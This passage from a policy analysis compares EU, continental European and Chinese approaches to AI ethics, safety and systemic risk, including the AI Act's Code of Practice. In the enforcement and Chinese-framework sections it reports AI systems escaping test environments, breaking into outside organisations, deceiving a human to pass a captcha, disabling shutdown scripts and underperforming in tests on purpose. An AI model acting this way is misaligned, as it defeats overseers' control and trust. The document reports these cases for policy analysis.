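The group's draft was openly commercial and wrote of using ethics "to develop a unique brand of AI". In a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, a German magazine about higher education, Metzinger called the basic European idea exactly right: if people can't trust American and Chinese technology on ethical grounds, trustworthy technology could be Europe's selling point. Even in 2019 he thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject, though "a compromise of which I am not proud".

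Smuha replies that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so critics who wanted law were complaining to the wrong people. Plenty of EU law already applied to AI, and the guidelines state explicitly that they are no substitute for regulation. In June 2019 the same group published policy recommendations calling on the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns. It also asked the EU to consider compulsory traceability, audits and advance oversight for AI that significantly affects people's lives.

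Later events count against the strong form of the charge. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some kinds of social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by the police, so parts of the red-line list later became law. A weaker form, that the ethics debate gave industry some extra time, has more support. Klöver and Fanta report that the group broke off its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because the guidelines were running late. The recommendations came out seven months later, which is not a long delay by EU standards.

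In the United States and Britain, critics often accuse the safety camp of serving the companies by talking about distant catastrophe. The man who wanted the Brussels text to include distant catastrophe also complained about corporate influence, but he accused the companies of hiding behind ethics.

### From the guidelines to the AI Act

In February 2020, the Commission then published a White Paper setting out options for legislation. Two of the group's ethicists, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, responded in Tagesspiegel Background with *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. They thought the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. According to Peschl, of the University of Vienna, they welcomed the emphasis on trustworthiness but found the ethical dimension almost absent.

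The AI Act nevertheless kept this vocabulary. Its first recital includes the aim of promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. They guide courts in interpreting the law but create no legal duties themselves. Recital 7 states that the common rules should take the 2019 guidelines into account, and Recital 27 lists all seven of the guidelines' requirements as non-binding principles.

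Several of them also became obligations. The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, and its rules for high-risk systems cover data governance, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The law would therefore require the maker of the hiring system to do much of what the group suggested in 2019. The Act mostly leaves societal and environmental well-being to voluntary codes. The long-term section has no direct counterpart in the recitals that cite the guidelines, and the rules for the most capable general-purpose models were added later.

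The Act relies on technical standards for the details. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Télécom Paris, draws on interviews with the experts who write them and finds that many of the moral choices are left to the standards. A fairness standard, for example, would have to set how large a gap between age groups is acceptable in the hiring software. The standards bodies avoid such decisions, so their drafts stay general and largely repeat the ethics charters the process started from. Large multinational companies, which can send whole teams, are also over-represented in this work, while academics and civil society groups struggle to find the time and money to take part.

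The phrase has also spread beyond the EU. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used it in its own AI principles in May 2019, and 42 governments signed up, including Japan, South Korea, Brazil and Colombia. A month later, the G20, which includes China, expressed support for principles drawn from the OECD's. Smuha points out that several members of the EU's expert group had also sat on the OECD's. When "trustworthy AI" appears in a Japanese or Colombian policy document, it may therefore have been borrowed from the EU and be poor evidence of how people there group the risks.

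## Systemic risk and fundamental rights in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for the most capable models are based on the legal concept of systemic risk. Article 3(65) sets three conditions for such a risk. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the products that other companies build on the model.

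The list in the second condition covers both camps' concerns. A model that helps someone make a pathogen threatens public health, and one that discriminates against millions of people threatens fundamental rights. The ethics camp's concerns have a harder time meeting the first condition, because small and old models discriminate too. Most of the later dispute was about how much that condition excludes.

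### Duties on models and duties on uses

A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into their products. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. This threshold is a rough proxy for capability, which is much harder to measure, and critics disagree about whether it is too high or too low. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, an assessment by a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, warns that a model trained with a tenth as much computation could still produce manipulative content at scale. The experts who drafted the detailed rules worried that the threshold would catch too many models. Their statement, which opens the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, explains that they wrote for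 about 5 to 15 companies and cites estimates that hundreds of models will soon pass 10^25 FLOP.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties under Article 55(1) for a company whose model is above the threshold. The company must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties apply regardless of how customers use the model.

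The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring depend instead on how the software is used, so they apply to even a tiny program if employers use it to decide who gets a job. If the program's maker builds it on another company's frontier model, each company has duties under a different set of rules, and it may be unclear which must deal with a bias that comes from the model.

### How rights moved down the list

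The Act leaves the details of Article 55 to a Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is the simplest way for companies to show that they comply. The Commission appointed independent experts to write it, and nearly 1,000 companies, organisations and researchers took part in the consultation. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) lists among the chairs for safety and security Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for warnings about catastrophic risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament.

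*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) follows the list of risks through four drafts. The first draft had a single list of six systemic risks. The second separated "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and loss of oversight, from "additional risks for consideration", which included fundamental rights. The third, in March 2025, kept the two tiers but weakened the wording again, so companies only had to give the second tier "potential consideration". That tier now covered risks to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images made or shared without consent.

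The upper tier had four entries. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote an example company safety policy based mainly on this draft. The policy's known unacceptable risks are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation worries both camps, while the other three belong to the safety camp's agenda.

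The Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights organisation with an office in Brussels, described the effects of the tiers in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). According to CDT, a company had to define an unacceptable level for each risk in the upper tier and have a process for withholding a model that reached it. For a risk in the lower tier, the company had to go further only if it judged the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the company had identified, so they could pass a model without testing it for discrimination.

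### The drafters' case and the answer

The drafters demoted these risks without calling them trivial. They argued that the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks that stem from frontier capabilities, and that harms to rights arise more clearly in particular applications. Other rules already cover those applications, including the Act's own rules for high-risk systems and the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. They also wanted to make compliance easy by using a type of safety framework that many companies already had.

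CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning*, a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, answers each of these points. Its signatories call the drafters' reading of the definition flawed. They point to Article 51, which also lets the Commission apply the rules to a model whose impact is equivalent to that of high-impact capabilities, and to a letter of 25 March 2025 in which legislators who had negotiated the Act made the same objection.

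On the wording alone, the drafters seem to have the better argument. Article 51 determines which models the rules cover, but it does less to settle which of those models' risks count. The definition's reference to fundamental rights also still has a purpose on their reading, since a model with frontier persuasion skills could undermine rights by manipulating voters. But Recital 110 gives bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risks, and it is hard to believe that the legislators meant to exclude them.

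The second dispute is over a factual question, whether rights harms grow with a model's capabilities. If they do, they may qualify as systemic risks even under the strict reading. CDT cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. The signatories quote the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that Bengio also led, which describes biased outputs, privacy violations and sexual abuse imagery as well-established harms of general-purpose AI. The dialect research is better evidence for their case, because the drafters' test was whether a harm is specific to the most advanced models, and a well-established harm need not be.

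The weakest claim is that other laws fill the gap. Suppose a frontier model ranks older applicants lower, and a small company sells hiring software built on it. Article 9 requires the company to manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or by providing adequate technical information. The company may be unable to change the model. The model's developer could, but Article 10's bias checks on training data apply to the developer only if it also sells the hiring software. The draft Code didn't require the developer to tell the company what it had done to detect bias.

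CDT finds similar gaps in the other laws. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of risks to fundamental rights. Data protection law may apply to a model, but regulators decide that case by case. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared the models to engines, arguing that it makes more sense to regulate an engine once than separately in every vehicle.

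On ease of compliance, the signatories reply that only one of the company frameworks the drafters cited aimed to address human rights and child abuse material meaningfully. Google's and Meta's omitted bias and discrimination. A Code modelled on these frameworks would therefore have the same omissions.

### Who signed

The 16 signatories included Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, and the European Writers' Council. Pour Demain and The Future Society, two think tanks usually associated with the safety camp, also signed. The signatories asked the Commission to give discrimination and abuse imagery the same standing as loss of control.

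This is better evidence of cooperation than a joint conference would be, because the draft already gave the safety organisations most of what they wanted, and they could have defended the short list but didn't. They did, however, give up little by cooperating. The letter asked for additions to the list and no removals, so nobody had to choose between the two sets of risks.

Some signatories had ties to Britain or the United States. 5Rights, Article 19 and the Ada Lovelace Institute are based in Britain, CDT Europe has an American parent, and one individual signatory works at the University of California. Organisations from the countries where the division exists cooperated across it in Brussels. They may have done so more because they were all trying to influence the same document than because of anything specifically European.

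Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), which comments on the first draft of the Code, comes closer to the Anglophone quarrel. The company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, objected that the chosen risks would take attention from better-documented harms. This is the distraction argument applied to what companies spend on compliance. In March 2025, Hugging Face, which had a commercial interest in the rules, repeated its concern and wanted the Code to let companies focus on more immediate risks.

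The joint letter instead blames pressure on the drafters. Its signatories feared that the chairs were cutting the Code down to persuade as many companies as possible to sign. Torchio and Goodger cite the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory as saying that industry had privileged access to meetings and dedicated workshops. They also report that American officials tried to influence the text. As with the red lines in 2019, the open conflict was largely between companies and the people who wanted firmer rules. This time, however, a leading safety researcher helped write the text that rights groups attacked.

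### The final text

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. Torchio and Goodger write that it no longer distinguishes between kinds of systemic risk, and ALLAI welcomed the end of the separation between "selected" and "other" risks. The Code did drop those labels, but Appendix 1 still has a hierarchy of risks.

| Risk | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
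| Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Companies always assess it | Companies always assess it |
| Discrimination, harm to privacy | On the optional list | Companies must consider it, and assess it fully if they find that it is systemic |
| Child abuse material, intimate images without consent | On the optional list | Same as for discrimination |

Under the final Code, a company identifies risks in two ways. The first starts from the five types of harm in the Act's definition, and the company has to draw on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, mental health, abuse imagery and "non-human welfare". It then decides whether each risk meets the definition, and Appendix 1.2 requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The second is a fixed list of the four risks that were in the upper tier of the third draft. The company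 has to assess these fully without first deciding whether they meet the definition.

A developer whose frontier model ranks older job applicants lower must put discrimination on its initial list of risks. If it then finds the same bias in much weaker models, it can conclude that the risk isn't specific to frontier models and assess it no further. It can't drop loss of control from the assessment this way. It must write scenarios of how loss of control could happen, test the model against them, and set measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

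The letter led to a real but limited change. Considering rights is no longer optional for companies, and discriminatory bias is now a listed source of systemic risk. But the drafters kept their main premise. In their closing statement, the chairs and vice-chairs still describe the link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the definition of systemic risk, and they ask the Commission to make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced models.

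ALLAI's objections to the final text of the Code are hard to assign to one camp. It had pressed for more attention to fundamental rights, but it also raises objections that a safety campaigner could have made. It complains that the Code lets companies decide how much systemic risk is acceptable, and it warns that powerful models could escape from a laboratory while a company uses them internally. It also cannot see when it would be right to release a model that makes weapons easier to produce or evades human control. Torchio and Goodger, who thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for their contributions, want a future version to add discrimination to the list of risks and to require reports before a company releases a model. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's terms, these documents come closer to bridging than the Code does, because the Code puts the two sets of risks in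 one appendix but handles them by different routes.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company €15 million or up to 3% of its global turnover. The Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026), adds "threats to fundamental rights" to the Code's four risks as if all five had equal standing.

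The first enforcement of the Act followed the safety agenda. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal questions to model developers on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk. Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that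 are not yet on the market.

Almost any regulator would have put two serious break-ins first, so the office's decision to do so is weak evidence of how it ranks discrimination. The office is also constrained by its capacity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people, while the Code's chairs had asked for 100 in the AI safety unit.

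Politicians who defended rights in the Code have also pressed for action on loss of control. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through Parliament as rapporteur, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Benifei was also behind the legislators' letter of March 2025.

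### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The frontier rules took effect on schedule, but the EU postponed many of the rules that protect rights. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 as a simplification, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the duties for high-risk uses such as employment, education and credit, due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. The drafters had relied on those duties when they argued that the Code could leave discrimination to other rules. Until then, neither the high-risk rules nor, in most cases, the Code will protect a rejected job applicant, though older discrimination and data protection laws still apply.

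The Omnibus did more about the other two risks in the joint letter. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says that since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent or produce child sexual abuse material. Legislators therefore went further than the signatories had asked, but through a ban on systems, roughly where the drafters had said such harms belonged. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the Omnibus widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias and gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

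The postponement is a harder test of the alliance than the Code was, because it weakened the protections that matter most to the ethics camp without changing when frontier enforcement starts. A safety organisation that opposed it would have been working for the ethics camp's cause. If Pour Demain and The Future Society opposed the delay alongside the rights groups, that would be stronger evidence of a common movement than their March 2025 signatures.

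## Ethics councils and parliamentary technology assessment in continental Europe

Governments and parliaments in continental Europe had permanent advisory bodies on new technology long before ChatGPT. National ethics councils, which grew out of bioethics (the study of moral questions in medicine and biology), advise on what a society should allow. Technology assessment offices study a technology's social effects, usually for a parliament. When AI became a political issue, both kinds of body took it up alongside subjects such as genome editing and heat pumps.

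This arrangement may make the division between AI ethics and AI safety weaker in continental Europe than in Britain or the United States. If one committee considers biased software, autonomous weapons and loss of control over AI, the people concerned with each have to work together and share a budget, so they are less likely to form rival camps. But a committee that never discussed loss of control would look just as united, so the argument depends on what these bodies have written.

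### Who sets the agenda

France founded its national bioethics council, the CCNE, in 1983. In 2019 the prime minister had it set up a pilot committee for digital ethics, the CNPEN. In Germany, a 2007 law lets the president of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, appoint 26 members to the German Ethics Council. The Bundestag proposes half of them and the federal government the other half. The council can choose its own topics or take requests from either body, and its opinions are not binding.

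The EU's counterpart is the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which has advised the president of the European Commission since 1991. The Commission appoints the group's 15 members after a call for applications, according to CZELO's *European Commission has appointed new members of the European Group on Ethics*. The University of Vienna (2025) describes the group's remit as covering every area of EU policy where new technology bears on ethics, society and fundamental rights.

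Technology assessment offices are closer to parliaments than ethics councils are. A research institute in Karlsruhe has run the German office, TAB, under contract since 1990. The Bundestag says it placed the office outside its administration partly to reduce the risk of party influence. According to TAB's *Technikfolgen abschätzen für Parlament und Gesellschaft* (2025), parliamentary committees and party groups propose topics, a small group of members chooses among them by consensus, and the research committee gives final approval. The same committee has to accept the finished report, which then enters parliamentary debate as an official paper.

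### Human control in 2018

An early case is the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems*, which the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies published in March 2018. Its nine principles range from dignity and privacy to sustainability, and under them the group discusses biased data, hacking and the use of AI as a weapon.

The group objected to the word "autonomous". In philosophy, autonomy means the capacity to set one's own rules and goals, which the group thought only people have. It concluded that the choice of which final goals technology serves can't be left to machines, "no matter how powerful they are". It also said users need to understand and predict a system well enough to intervene or shut it down when they think morality requires it.

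A safety researcher would agree with all of this but would also ask whether a very capable system would resist being shut down. The group didn't raise that question. It treated control as something designers and governments owe to people.

The group also showed no hostility to the safety camp. It called the Asilomar AI Principles, a Future of Life Institute project, one of the leading initiatives for responsible AI. In the same month, the European Commission (2018) announced that its own AI guidelines would build on the group's statement. The section on self-improving AI that later divided the High-Level Expert Group therefore had no precedent in the statement the guidelines were supposed to build on.

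### The German Ethics Council and the question of intention

In October 2020, the president of the Bundestag asked the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) for an opinion on the relationship between humans and machines. The council published *Mensch und Maschine* (2023) two days before the date on the pause letter. The council's 24 listed members included five lawyers, four people with doctorates in theology and a regional bishop.

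The council's central test is whether AI extends or diminishes human authorship, meaning people's ability to act for reasons and answer for what they do. It applied the test to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. In a welfare office, for example, software that estimates the danger to a child can correct a caseworker's intuition, but the caseworker may also start to accept every score without checking it. Officials usually have to justify departing from the software, and the council suggested examining whether they should instead have to justify following it.

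Ten themes run through all four fields, among them bias, surveillance, lost skills, misuse and dependence on AI in critical infrastructure. Loss of control isn't one of them, but two of the council's warnings describe ways people could lose a good deal of control without any machine turning against them. The first is that software meant only to advise can gradually become the real decision-maker. The second is that societies become more vulnerable when systems nobody fully understands help to run power grids.

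The council said little about catastrophic risks from AI, mainly for philosophical reasons. It distinguished narrow AI, which performs specific tasks in one domain, from broad AI, which works across many, and said they differ in degree. Strong AI would have mental states, insight and emotions. The council called this a "vision" and doubted that machines could ever have human reason. It argued that existing software doesn't act or decide, because it has no intentions.

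This doesn't answer the safety camp. The argument that Swoboda and colleagues set out requires a very capable system with the wrong goal, but the system doesn't have to feel anything. It could be what the council calls broad AI. The council might reply that a machine without intentions can't have a goal in the full sense, but the chess and Go software it mentions evidently doesn't need intentions of that kind to beat people.

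### The French committee's two positions

France's digital ethics committee, CNPEN, was blunter. Its *Ethical issues of generative artificial intelligence systems* (2023), written at the request of the digital minister, criticised the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Google for talking about AGI. It argued that such talk avoids concrete issues "in favour of an unattainable but still fascinating horizon" and strengthens the companies' position in debates on regulation.

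This is close to the distraction argument, except that the committee aimed it at company leaders rather than safety researchers. The committee supports it mainly with the historical observation that, since the 19th century, people have tended to greet new technologies as either salvation or apocalypse. That pattern may explain why AGI fascinates people, but it can't show that AGI is unattainable.

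Later in the same document, the committee discussed a problem that safety researchers would consider part of their field. Large models can develop "emergent behaviours" that smaller models lack and that designers struggle to predict. The committee gave the example of an early version of GPT-4 that pretended to be visually impaired so that an internet user would solve a captcha, a test meant to keep programs out. It recommended that developers study such behaviour before releasing a model, possibly with an independent "red team" that tries to make the model misbehave, and publish the results on release.

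On open release, the committee drew on its background in bioethics. It compared AI models to research in biology that others could misuse, and considered several of the CCNE's 2019 recommendations on such research relevant to AI. The committee rejected the safety camp's forecast but was willing to use some of its methods. For its proposal to watermark AI-generated text, it cited, among other sources, a lecture on AI safety that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had given to an effective altruism group. The opinion also deals with poorly paid workers who train models, energy use and the dominance of English.

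### A ChatGPT study for the Bundestag

TAB had ten weeks for its first study of ChatGPT. The research committee commissioned it on 10 February 2023 and scheduled a public session on it for 26 April (TAB, *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems*, 2023; TAB, *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag*, 2023). TAB had no time to commission outside experts, so *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht, 2023) draws mostly on published literature, two workshops and online debate.

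The summary of Albrecht's study lists risks such as biased answers, false statements, disinformation, phishing, unequal access, and the concentration of development in a few rich companies, but not loss of control. Albrecht mostly used information from before 24 March 2023, so the study largely predates the public quarrel over the pause letter.

Albrecht described, without taking sides, a disagreement that bears on the division between AI ethics and AI safety. Some researchers hold that language models only simulate understanding, as the "Stochastic Parrots" paper argues, while others expect further abilities to appear as models grow. In a separate text, Albrecht describes technology assessment as an "honest broker" between parties and a counterweight to hype. That role is sensible for a parliamentary office, but it may also make staff quick to treat talk of superintelligence as hype.

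| Text | Harms from systems in use | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Group on Ethics, 2018 | Bias, privacy, manipulation, unclear responsibility | Weapons, cyberattacks | People must be able to shut systems down; no takeover scenario |
| German Ethics Council, 2023 | Bias, surveillance, lost skills, dependence | Dual use | Only as a gradual handover of decisions to software |
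| CNPEN, 2023 | Bias, falsehoods, manipulation, energy use | Disinformation, dual use | AGI dismissed as unattainable; tests for unexpected behaviour recommended |
| Albrecht for TAB, 2023 (summary) | Bias, falsehoods, inequality | Disinformation, phishing | Not listed |

### Advanced AI in 2025 and 2026

More recent work covers newer systems but mostly follows the same pattern. In Austria, the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Technology Assessment (ÖAW-ITA) writes short briefs for parliament. Its brief on generative AI, ÖAW-ITA (2023), last updated in November 2024, described hostile machines as a fantasy that research was still far from realising. Its brief on AI agents, ÖAW-ITA (2025), raised unreliability, liability and the protection of sensitive data. In May 2026, ÖAW-ITA (2026) discussed deskilling.

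In June 2026, the Bundestag's research committee approved TAB's programme for 2026 and 2027, choosing three large projects and nine shorter studies from about 50 proposals. One will examine the potential and risks of AI agents, and others cover AI in healthcare, culture and lawmaking. None is explicitly about AGI or loss of control, but the study of agents could include either, as could one of six planned briefs on topics including security and digitalisation.

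Other German organisations have addressed AGI directly. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a network of AI experts, published a short paper on how AGI might work and whether it is possible, with a diagram that describes superintelligence as "like in science fiction". A month after the committee approved TAB's programme, Bitkom, the digital industry's trade association, went much further and called for AGI preparedness to become a national priority. *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026) says AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, and argues that Germany is poorly prepared for its effects on the economy, society and security.

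Bitkom's paper partly fits the French committee's suspicion that AGI is a story companies tell. But the paper takes its definition of AGI from the International AI Safety Report and calls on the state to prepare, which would be strange if the aim were to distract the state. The paper also weakens the explanation that the standing bodies were silent on AGI because nobody in Germany had raised it.

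### Whether a shared table prevents camps

One objection to the argument from a unified venue is that these bodies look united because they leave out one set of concerns. The four texts in the table strongly support this objection. All of them cover the ethics camp's concerns at length and include some form of misuse, but none examines in detail how people might lose control of a highly capable system. By the standard set for the four tests, this is closer to one camp being absent than to the two camps having overcome their division.

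A defender can reply that the mandates are open. The German council may choose any topic, the European Group on Ethics has a very wide remit, and any party group in the Bundestag can propose a study to TAB. On this view, leaving out loss of control was a judgement about priorities, which the same people could revise without a new institute or funder. The French opinion best supports this reply, because the committee thought AGI unattainable but still asked for tests of unpredictable behaviour.

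However, an open mandate doesn't guarantee that a topic will be studied. The members of parliament who choose TAB's topics do so by consensus, which favours subjects that every party considers serious. This protects the office's reputation for neutrality, but a risk that half the parties regard as science fiction will struggle to get a study, even if the other half think it urgent.

The agreement between the German and Austrian texts is also weaker evidence than the number of bodies suggests, because the texts aren't fully independent judgements. Armin Grunwald, who heads TAB, sat on the German Ethics Council when it wrote its 2023 opinion, and the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB also worked on the Austrian brief about generative AI.

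The High-Level Expert Group is a better test than the councils of whether a shared venue prevents conflict between the two camps, because it had members from both. The reported threats to leave the group suggest that it doesn't. The councils have probably avoided such conflict more because their members agree that loss of control over AI is a remote prospect.

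## What 安全 means in Chinese AI policy

Chinese officials write about loss of control over AI, a subject that Europe's ethics councils and technology assessment offices mostly left out of their AI reports. Chinese officials usually treat it as one kind of 安全 (anquan), a word that can mean either safety or security. They also use the word for protection against hackers, data leaks and banned political speech, so a Chinese text on "AI 安全" may have little to do with the AI safety camp's concerns.

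Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("this 安全 is not that 安全"), separates the two meanings of 安全, defining safety as freedom from intolerable harm that nobody intended and security as the ability to withstand hostile threats. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University's school of cybersecurity, wants Chinese computer scientists to keep 安全 for safety and use 安保 for security, except in legal terms and the names of existing standards. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, complain that writers in English also sometimes use "safety" and "security" interchangeably.

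English has separate words for safety and security, and in February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, gives the old name in Chinese but the new one only in English. The two names would presumably have been identical in Chinese, since 安全 covers both words.

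### What the compounds cover

Suppose a Chinese city runs a chatbot that answers residents' questions. Content security (内容安全) means the chatbot doesn't produce material the authorities ban. Data security (数据安全) means residents' records don't leak and nobody tampers with the training data. Network security, also translated as cybersecurity (网络安全), means keeping intruders out of the servers. National security (国家安全) is wider and could include protection against a foreign government cutting off the supply of chips. A safety researcher would also ask whether the chatbot does what its operators intend and stops when they tell it to.

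For a failure of that last kind, Chinese writers use 失控, loss of control, which is also ambiguous. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a Tsinghua University centre on international security, reports that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the term. It proposes that 失控 means either that a system doesn't pursue the goals people intended or that people can't effectively supervise it and intervene. But one of its examples is the 失控 of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This means that terrorists get hold of the knowledge, which can happen without an AI system disobeying anyone.

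"Controllable" can mislead in the same way. Party leaders promised for years to keep AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Sheehan concludes from the context that they mainly meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology.

### 人工智能安全 in two documents

The phrase 人工智能安全, "AI 安全", appears in the decision of the Communist Party's Third Plenum in July 2024, a policy blueprint that the leadership issues about every five years. The official English version translates the clause as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan thinks "safety" is the right translation. The clause is in a subsection on public security governance, along with disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, while a separate section covers AI-generated content.

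An English reader misses that the subsection belongs to a larger section on national security, and that the Chinese text uses 安全 for both food "safety" and network "security". Official commentary didn't make clear which AI risks the leaders had in mind. One explainer mentioned employment, privacy and international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for "frontier safety technology" for large models.

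CAICT uses the same phrase, "content security", to describe what is tested by the 人工智能安全基准测试, a set of tests from a Chinese industry alliance with the English name "AI Safety Benchmark". The tests cover content, data and technology ethics, and one of their stated purposes is to help companies stay within compliance limits. "AI content security benchmark" would be a more accurate name.

Someone who reads only the English name might expect tests of whether a model would seek power, and the first edition, in April 2024, did cover "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to the translator Jeffrey Ding in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The update for early 2025 reported only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Ding translates 安全 as "safety/security", which avoids choosing the wrong word but leaves the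 reader to decide which meaning applies.

### Three versions of one framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is China's broadest official list of AI risks. It is non-binding guidance from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which answers to the main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). 安全 appears twice on the title page of the third version, as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name.

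TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European standards office in China, version 1.0 had two classes of risk: inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, and application risks, which come from its use. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists three classes, but seems to apply the second version's structure to the first.

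TC260's 2024 *AI Safety Governance Framework* sorts application risks into network, real-world, cognitive and ethical domains. It classes a future loss of human control over AI, the safety camp's central worry, as an ethical risk, along with discrimination and disruption of the social order.

In version 2.0, released in September 2025, TC260 added a third class, derivative risks, for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. These include lost jobs, energy use, amplified bias and damage to education. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also points to new material on open-source models, whose defects can spread to whatever others build on them. TC260 gave weapons more attention too, although Geopolitechs notes that version 1.0 already mentioned nuclear and biochemical knowledge. The proposed remedies included keeping sensitive weapons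 data out of training and fitting systems with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

The passage on loss of control in 2.0, which CISS quotes in full, describes AI that makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. A safety researcher would find most of this familiar, but the safety camp's argument doesn't require AI to be self-aware.

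TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) relies less on that scenario. Its section on model risks, which starts with hallucinations, now also covers models that take permissions nobody gave them, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A box describes reported cases in which models disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately underperformed in tests, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. In the preface, TC260 adds that AI is showing signs of recursively improving itself, and that its speed and direction may exceed what people can foresee and control.

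| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | Same three |
| Main additions | First version | Open-source models, job losses, more detail on weapons | AI agents, robots, AI-driven cyberattacks, models that deceive or disobey |
| Bias | Inherent and ethical | Inherent and derivative | Inherent, with effects on ethical norms under derivative |
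| Loss of control | Ethical | Derivative | Derivative, with early signs under inherent |

TC260's 2026 list mixes different kinds of risk without explaining why they belong together. The inherent risks include biased algorithms, models that refuse orders, and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. The section on robots covers physical injury, emotional dependence and missing ethical norms. A single sentence at the start of the chapter covers AI's effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, as well as its possible escape from human control.

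### What the regulator stressed in September 2026

TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 worked under the CAC's guidance with institutes that included the CAC's data and technology centre. Four days earlier, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* had reported that the regulator was flagging loss of control and the biological risks of AI.

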